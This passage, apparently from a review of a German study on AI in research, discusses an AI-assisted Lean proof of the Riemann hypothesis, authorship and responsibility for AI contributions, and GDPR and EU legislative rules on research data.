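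Gethmann writes that a proof has to be searched for, even when it is already certain that one exists, and that this search differs fundamentally from running an algorithm. Proofs do still have to be searched for, since nobody finds one like this by working through every possible derivation. But the search is not fundamentally different from running an algorithm, because Claude is a program and it took part in the search. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, this proof alone does not show that a machine can search unaided. But Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Gethmann mistakenly treats an algorithm as a recipe whose designer already knows the way to the solution. A language model follows fixed arithmetic when it runs, but it works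 on a mathematical problem by trying ideas, dropping them and trying others.

His claim that someone must set the purpose beforehand fares better. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, and people decided that it was worth solving. People also had to confirm that the code was about the right problem. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certificate that Lean's users issued one day after the release, four conditions had to hold:

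1. The formal statement in Lean's mathematical library really expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Programs can settle the last three. For the first, the communities relied on experts who had examined the statement.

Gethmann also requires any procedure of justification to follow rules that anyone can repeat, leave no gaps and contain no circular reasoning. The Lean proof meets these requirements more strictly than most published proofs do. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports compiling all 175,187 files on University of Waterloo computers and finding that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker went through 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.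 Rubinstein had Claude's help with these checks too, but he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat them.

It is debatable whether anyone knows, in Gethmann's sense, that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge can answer any doubter by handing over the code. But Gethmann also expects a knower to be able, in principle, to go through the justification step by step, and 17 million lines meet that condition only on a generous reading of "in principle". On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks. A readable account is taking longer. Rubinstein's working guide, a 265-page draft of 22 November written with three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. So mathematicians could justify the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is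 true before they could explain to each other why it is.

Gethmann's point about accountability still holds. In August 2026 Alpöge had announced another result, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Abouzaid, who found it so badly written that checking it would take a while. Alpöge publicly took the blame for the write-up. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge made the claim and the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for it. A sceptic can check a Lean proof without trusting anybody, so accountability matters less for its correctness than it does in the experimental sciences, the book's main subject, where readers usually have to trust that the measurements took place as described.

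This also limits what researchers can infer about their future from Gethmann's thesis. If people are irreplaceable because someone must answer for results, one person could answer for the output of many machines, so the thesis would hold even if most research jobs disappeared.

### Originating, signing and answering for a result

The same people used to find a result, sign the paper and answer for its errors, so there was little need to distinguish these roles. Gethmann ties finding a result to answering for its errors, because he holds that only an originator can deserve blame. In practice, people often answer for things they did not do themselves, as an employer does for staff or a manufacturer for a product. Claude could therefore have found a decisive step for which Alpöge answers, whether or not one calls Claude an originator.

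Chapter 3 contains no rule about who should sign a scientific paper, and Gethmann uses "author" there to mean the speaker of an utterance. But his theory of assertion implies that only those who can defend a paper should sign it, because a paper asserts something, and asserting something means being ready to justify it.

Most publishers reason similarly. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of research, likewise stated in September 2023 that only natural persons who act responsibly can appear as authors, and that they should disclose which generative models they used, for what purpose and to what extent.

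Mathematicians have gone further and rejected AI authorship on principle. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, came from 16 researchers at 15 universities. In presenting it, Leiden University (2026) asks separately who is responsible for errors and who gets credit for correct results, and the declaration assigns both to people. According to The Next Web, the declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose all use of AI tools, remain personally responsible for correctness and refuse authorship to AI systems.

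Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a newsletter post defending the declaration, reports that several mathematicians did not sign because they would sometimes credit an AI system that had produced a valid proof. The post replies that the declaration takes a political position and does not deduce it from a universal concept of an author. This defence is more modest than Gethmann's and also better, because who may sign a paper depends on the purpose a community gives to signatures, and a community can decide that they should identify the people responsible for the paper.

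Read strictly, the DFG's 2019 code of conduct could leave a correct and important result without any author if a machine has done most of the work. Under the code, authors must have made a genuine, identifiable contribution to the content and must share responsibility for the publication. An AI system may have made such a contribution, but it cannot share responsibility. The person who typed the question and checked the answer can, but their own contribution may barely qualify.

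AI companies have found different ways around this. The technical paper on the Erdős unit distance problem (how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart) lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Computational Complexity's writers that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. This is compatible with Gethmann's theory, because he allows groups to be parties to a justification discourse, and a company can correct or withdraw a paper. But readers with a question about a particular step still need to know whom to ask. Listing a company as the author would also break the Association for Computing Machinery's rule, cited by Silicon Reckoner, that authors must be identifiable human beings.

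Anthropic lists Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* This may describe the work more honestly than leaving the model out. But readers who find a mistake cannot hold Claude responsible, so the paper also has to name the people who take responsibility for it. Not everyone who works with Claude follows Anthropic's practice. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge alone on the Riemann proof, while Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof".

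Such cases are no longer rare. Abrishami (2026) found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and that 6 percent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship.

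If AI does more of the proving, people will have to earn credit for other work. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. That leaves choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility. Choosing the problem and taking responsibility are close to what Gethmann reserves for people. But as the tools improve, less work would qualify for credit, so an observation that earned credit one year might earn none the next.

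Etingof and Gerovitch would rather change how mathematicians judge each other. They want mathematicians to give up their "ownership culture", in which people compete for priority and long lists of publications. They propose that hiring and graduate education rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. Candidates would then have to explain a result and defend it against doubts, which is very nearly how Gethmann defines knowing it.

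## What rules does the study want for AI in research?

Gethmann and colleagues ask researchers, who are responsible for their results and the data behind them, to disclose their data and methods and to learn more about AI. They also ask lawmakers to make the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, clearer and more favorable to publicly funded research. They propose no new bans on AI in research. Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2022) lays the legal groundwork in *Die Regulierungsperspektive von KI/BigData in der Wissenschaft*. There she defends the existing legal limits on using data about people more firmly than the group does in its joint recommendations, which she also signed.

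### Freedom of science against data protection

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the German constitution both protect freedom of science. This freedom includes the choice of methods, so it covers the use of machine learning. The German constitution lists no grounds for restricting it, so lawmakers can do so only to protect something else of constitutional rank. They already restrict experiments with dangerous chemicals, animals and embryonic stem cells on this basis.

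Data protection has constitutional rank too. The main reason, which Germany's Constitutional Court gave in a 1983 judgment on the census, is that people who fear the consequences of being observed may stop using their freedoms. Neither right outranks the other, so lawmakers have to balance them. Spiecker genannt Döhmann calls this conflict one of the great unsolved problems in the use of AI.

She distinguishes two situations. In the first, researchers use AI to study data about other people, and their freedom of science conflicts with those people's data protection rights. In the second, a university uses AI to assess its researchers, for example to compare their publications or distribute money. The researchers can then appeal to both freedom of science and data protection, while the university claims its own freedom of science. She saw little use of AI for such assessments at the time,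 and she concentrates on the first situation.

She also concludes that researchers could not pass their legal duties on to an AI system that works largely by itself. AI systems have no legal personality, and even if they had one, the GDPR's rules on joint responsibility would keep the researchers liable alongside them. Gethmann reaches much the same conclusion in chapter 3 on philosophical grounds.

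### Purposes stated in advance

The GDPR covers only personal data, but the term is broad. It includes records with codes instead of names if somebody could lawfully link the codes back to the people. Under the rule of purpose limitation, anyone who collects personal data must have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, and may later use the data only for compatible purposes. Storing data counts as using them, so institutions may not keep them just in case. The rule of data minimisation forbids processing more personal data than the purpose requires.

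Spiecker genannt Döhmann expects researchers to state what kind of research they plan, who will take part and how they will use the results, because "research" alone is too vague to count as a purpose. The more a project intrudes on people's lives, the more precise they must be. A cancer study with genetic data needs a more detailed description than a study of how often people go to the dentist.

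Exploratory machine learning fits badly with both rules. Researchers who let a program search for unknown patterns can't say beforehand which pattern they are looking for or which data are superfluous. Spiecker genannt Döhmann concludes that an analysis without hypotheses or a prior direction is incompatible with the GDPR, though she thinks this affects only a narrow part of AI.

Her conclusion is too strict if it means that every project needs a hypothesis. Researchers can have a direction without one, such as when they look for unknown subtypes of a known disease. Under Recital 33 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, people can consent to whole areas of research, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purpose when they collect data. So the GDPR doesn't rule out searching without a hypothesis, but the search must stay within a defined field.

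### The exception for research

Article 5(1)(b) sets out purpose limitation but relaxes it for science. If researchers provide suitable safeguards, further use of data for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose, even if that purpose was quite different. Article 89 also lets member states restrict some rights of the people whose data is used, as long as other safeguards compensate.

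Spiecker genannt Döhmann reads the exception as a presumption that can be rebutted. In her view, researchers must still apply the test in Article 6(4) and consider how closely the old and new purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people. She considers AI particularly intrusive because it needs so much data and links them so closely. Researchers who use it should therefore not assume that the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

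Spiecker genannt Döhmann also limits who can use the exception. The GDPR does not define research, and its preamble recommends a broad reading that includes applied and privately funded work. She objects that little data protection would remain if every search for knowledge qualified. She requires recognised scientific methods and a benefit to the public, so researchers must intend to publish. A company that keeps its findings secret to get ahead of competitors does not qualify, and neither does a developer who only improves a system already in use. Her test is clear for a university clinic but less clear for an AI company that publishes a paper and keeps the model to itself.

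### An illustration: searching patient records

In an invented case, a university hospital holds the records of 50,000 heart patients, which its doctors collected for treatment. A research group at the hospital wants to use a program to sort the patients into groups that nobody has described before.

1. **Purpose.** "Medical research" would be too vague. "Finding subtypes of heart failure that respond differently to drugs", with the names of the partners and a plan for publication, would probably do.
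2. **Compatibility.** The doctors collected the data for treatment, but the exception for research applies. The group still has to run the Article 6(4) test, where the sensitivity of the data counts against it and the close link to the patients' own illness counts in its favour.
3. **Permission.** Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data special protection, so the group needs the patients' explicit consent or a law that allows the research without it.
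4. **Minimisation.** The group doesn't need names. But should it delete postcodes? They make it easier to identify patients, but they might also reveal an effect of air pollution that nobody suspected.
5. **New questions.** If the program finds an unexpected link between a heart drug and depression, the group has to check whether its stated purpose covers a study of depression. An insurer that wanted to use the program on its customers could not rely on the exception at all, because that would be an application and not research.

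The fourth step, minimisation, is the hardest. It limits very little if the group may keep every data field that could conceivably matter, but a group that must justify each field beforehand will mostly find what it already suspected.

Chance also creates a scientific problem here. Suppose the group compares 2,000 recorded features with the patients' response to a drug, and none of the features is actually related to that response. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 100 would still look significant by chance. The group therefore has to test its findings on patients whose records it did not search, which requires even more data.

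### Joint projects

Research with AI often needs more data and computing power than one institution has. Companies can rely on centuries of law about partnerships, but German public law offers universities hardly anything comparable. Partners have to negotiate a contract for each project, with terms on issues such as copyright, voting rights, budgets and what happens when somebody leaves. Some agreements between institutions in different German states need a vote in parliament.

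In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that an organisation can share responsibility for a partner's data processing if it benefits from it. Spiecker genannt Döhmann infers that each partner in a research project must fear liability for the others' breaches. The court also said that joint responsibility need not mean equal responsibility, so the risk is probably smaller than she suggests. Partners still have good reason to agree on strict security rules. Working with partners outside Europe is also harder, because the EU recognises only a few countries' data protection as equivalent to its own. When a researcher moves to another university, it is unclear who may use the data and who has to delete them.

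### Should the rules be looser?

Gethmann and colleagues argue for looser data protection rules because purpose limitation suits traditional research, which starts with a question, but not the search for patterns in unstructured data. They admit that the GDPR is not hostile to research in principle, since it contains exceptions and courts can interpret it generously. But researchers have to work out for themselves what is lawful, and the group wants to spare them this uncertainty. Deletion rules also make it harder to check published results for errors such as data leakage.

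Spiecker genannt Döhmann counters that purpose limitation helps researchers too, because people are more willing to share data if they can foresee what will happen to it. She gives no figures for this, but it is plausible, especially in medicine, where patients who distrust a hospital may withhold information their doctors need. A precise purpose also makes it easier for researchers to show that they acted lawfully.

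Her other argument is weaker. She says that letting AI produce chance results without a hypothesis is scientifically disputed, and she doubts that such work deserves much protection. This is a fair objection to publishing patterns found this way as findings. But as Schmidt notes, such patterns can suggest new experiments, and researchers can guard against chance findings by testing the patterns on new data.

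Whether the researchers had a hypothesis matters less to patients than who can see their records and what those people may do with them. Lawmakers could therefore allow records to be used for broader purposes and in return control access more strictly. Neither chapter 6 nor the recommendations develop this idea, although Spiecker genannt Döhmann calls for procedural safeguards.

### Fields with little data

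Spiecker genannt Döhmann expects the use of AI to become a new factor in how others judge research. Researchers may have to justify both using it and not using it. In chapter 7, the whole group warns that AI-based research could create one-sided benchmarks that favour fields with a lot of data. A historian who interprets forty letters might then lose out to a team that analyses ten million newspaper pages, because reviewers can count the team's data sets and programs.

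Gethmann and colleagues present this as a forecast and give no evidence that it had happened. They mention that the Wissenschaftsrat, which advises the German government on science, takes the same position. They want reviewers to adapt their criteria where necessary but don't say which criteria should change or how.

### The nine recommendations

The group addresses five recommendations to research, two to training and two to regulation.

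| Addressee | Recommendation | Reason in chapter 7 | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1. Keep to proven quality standards, make data accessible and name the methods of calculation | Others can then follow and test the results | Yes for data and methods; the rest restates existing norms |
| Research | 2. Introduce rules that build trust | Opaque systems make results harder to accept | No, it names no particular rule |
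| Research | 3. Disclose early the technical standards behind AI systems | Bias becomes easier to spot, and researchers stay alert | Only once someone defines the standards |
| Research | 4. Have computing expertise in every project that uses AI | It prevents naive use | Yes |
| Research | 5. Researchers should see themselves as the originators of their work | Opaque methods need people who reflect on them | No, it restates chapter 3 |
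| Training | 6. Provide compulsory courses on AI | Researchers need theory and practice | Yes |
| Training | 7. Use these courses to take the hype out of AI | Researchers keep their own judgement | Hardly |
| Regulation | 8. Keep competition between disciplines fair | Fields with little data could lose funding | Not without a measure of fairness |
| Regulation | 9. Make the GDPR clearer for publicly funded, data-intensive research | Its rules don't suit exploratory work | Partly; anyone can see a new wording, but only practice shows whether it is clearer |

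Some of the explanations under the recommendations are more useful than the headlines. Under the fourth recommendation, the group asks each project to set quality measures that limit what its AI system may be used for. A funder could easily require such measures in an application. Under the third, the group asks for more funding for explainable AI.

The first recommendation, that data should be accessible, conflicts with data protection, and the group does not resolve this. A hospital, for example, cannot simply publish its patients' records. Spiecker genannt Döhmann notes that journals increasingly ask for data sets, which lets more people reuse the data and may give a researcher's direct competitors access during peer review. Controlled access for qualified reviewers would be a reasonable compromise, but the recommendation does not include it.

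### The AI Act and official guidelines

Spiecker genannt Döhmann complained that the draft AI Act of April 2021 hardly considered research. But the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exemption does not change the GDPR, so it would not have helped the group with the heart patients.

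From February 2025, the Act also required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about these systems. This duty of AI literacy came close to the sixth recommendation, although it did not prescribe courses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on member states and the Commission itself to encourage staff training in AI.

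Spiecker genannt Döhmann found guidelines for researchers scarce, but some have since appeared. In its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024, the Commission asks researchers to remain responsible for their results, disclose substantial use of AI, protect confidential data and keep learning how to use the tools. In its statement of September 2023, the research funder DFG also told reviewers not to use generative models for their reviews, because applications are confidential. Both texts are more concrete than the group's second and fifth recommendations, but neither settles whether fields with little data are treated fairly.

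### The dispute over the GDPR's research rules

The ninth recommendation is now the subject of a legislative dispute. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. It would treat further use of data for research as compatible regardless of Article 6(4), which would remove the test that Spiecker genannt Döhmann wants to keep.

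The package would also define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. Under the Commission's text, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), research would have to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society and follow the ethical standards of its field. It could also serve a commercial interest. The definition does not require publication, so it is looser than Spiecker genannt Döhmann's. It would also help companies, whereas the group asked for clearer rules only for publicly funded research.

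The European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about this. According to Wyber, Aura Salla follows the OECD's model for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to independent work in the public interest. Some other members want the law to state that developing and training AI can be research, and others want it to state that it cannot. Wyber argues for some definition of research, because without one, regulators and courts have to decide case by case.

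The member states agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and make AI training easier. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) criticises the position for often coming at the expense of data protection. Science Europe, an association of research organisations and funders, welcomes the states' progress on the definition of research in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (November 2026), but asks that the definition explicitly include exploratory research and studies that try to reproduce earlier results.

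None of this was law by early December 2026, so Article 5(1)(b) still applied as it did when Spiecker genannt Döhmann wrote her chapter. Parliament had paused its talks after a split within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv.

### German law on health and research data

Germany has moved faster on health data. Its Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals and other care providers use their own treatment records for medical research without asking each patient for consent. They must replace patients' names with codes and generally may not pass the data on. The group in the invented example could probably use the records within its own hospital, but would need patients' consent or another legal basis to share them with a partner.

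A broader Research Data Act is still a draft. According to forschungsdaten.info's notice *BMFTR*, the research ministry published a first version in January 2026 and a revised one in November, which was in its second round of consultation between ministries. The bill would create a German Centre for Microdata, where researchers could link data from public bodies and analyse them through secure remote access. The November version adds social and health data.

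The RatSWD, which advises the German government on data for social and economic research, supports the bill. RatSWD (2026) particularly welcomes that labour market and social data could be linked with other data without being limited to a specific purpose. It also approves of keeping data at the centre for 50 years instead of ten, so that others can repeat the analyses. Germany's large research organisations approve of much of the bill but want some changes, according to forschungsdaten.info's *Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen*.

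The data protection authorities of the German states object to several of the same provisions. In their joint statement (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2026), they call the basis for such long storage insufficient and want an independent, multidisciplinary body to help examine requests for access. They also have doubts about using people's tax numbers to link their records. But they welcome the centre itself, criminal penalties for breaches of research secrecy, and a right to object without giving reasons. The bill combines broader use with tighter control of access, and the two sides mainly disagree about whether that control is tight enough.
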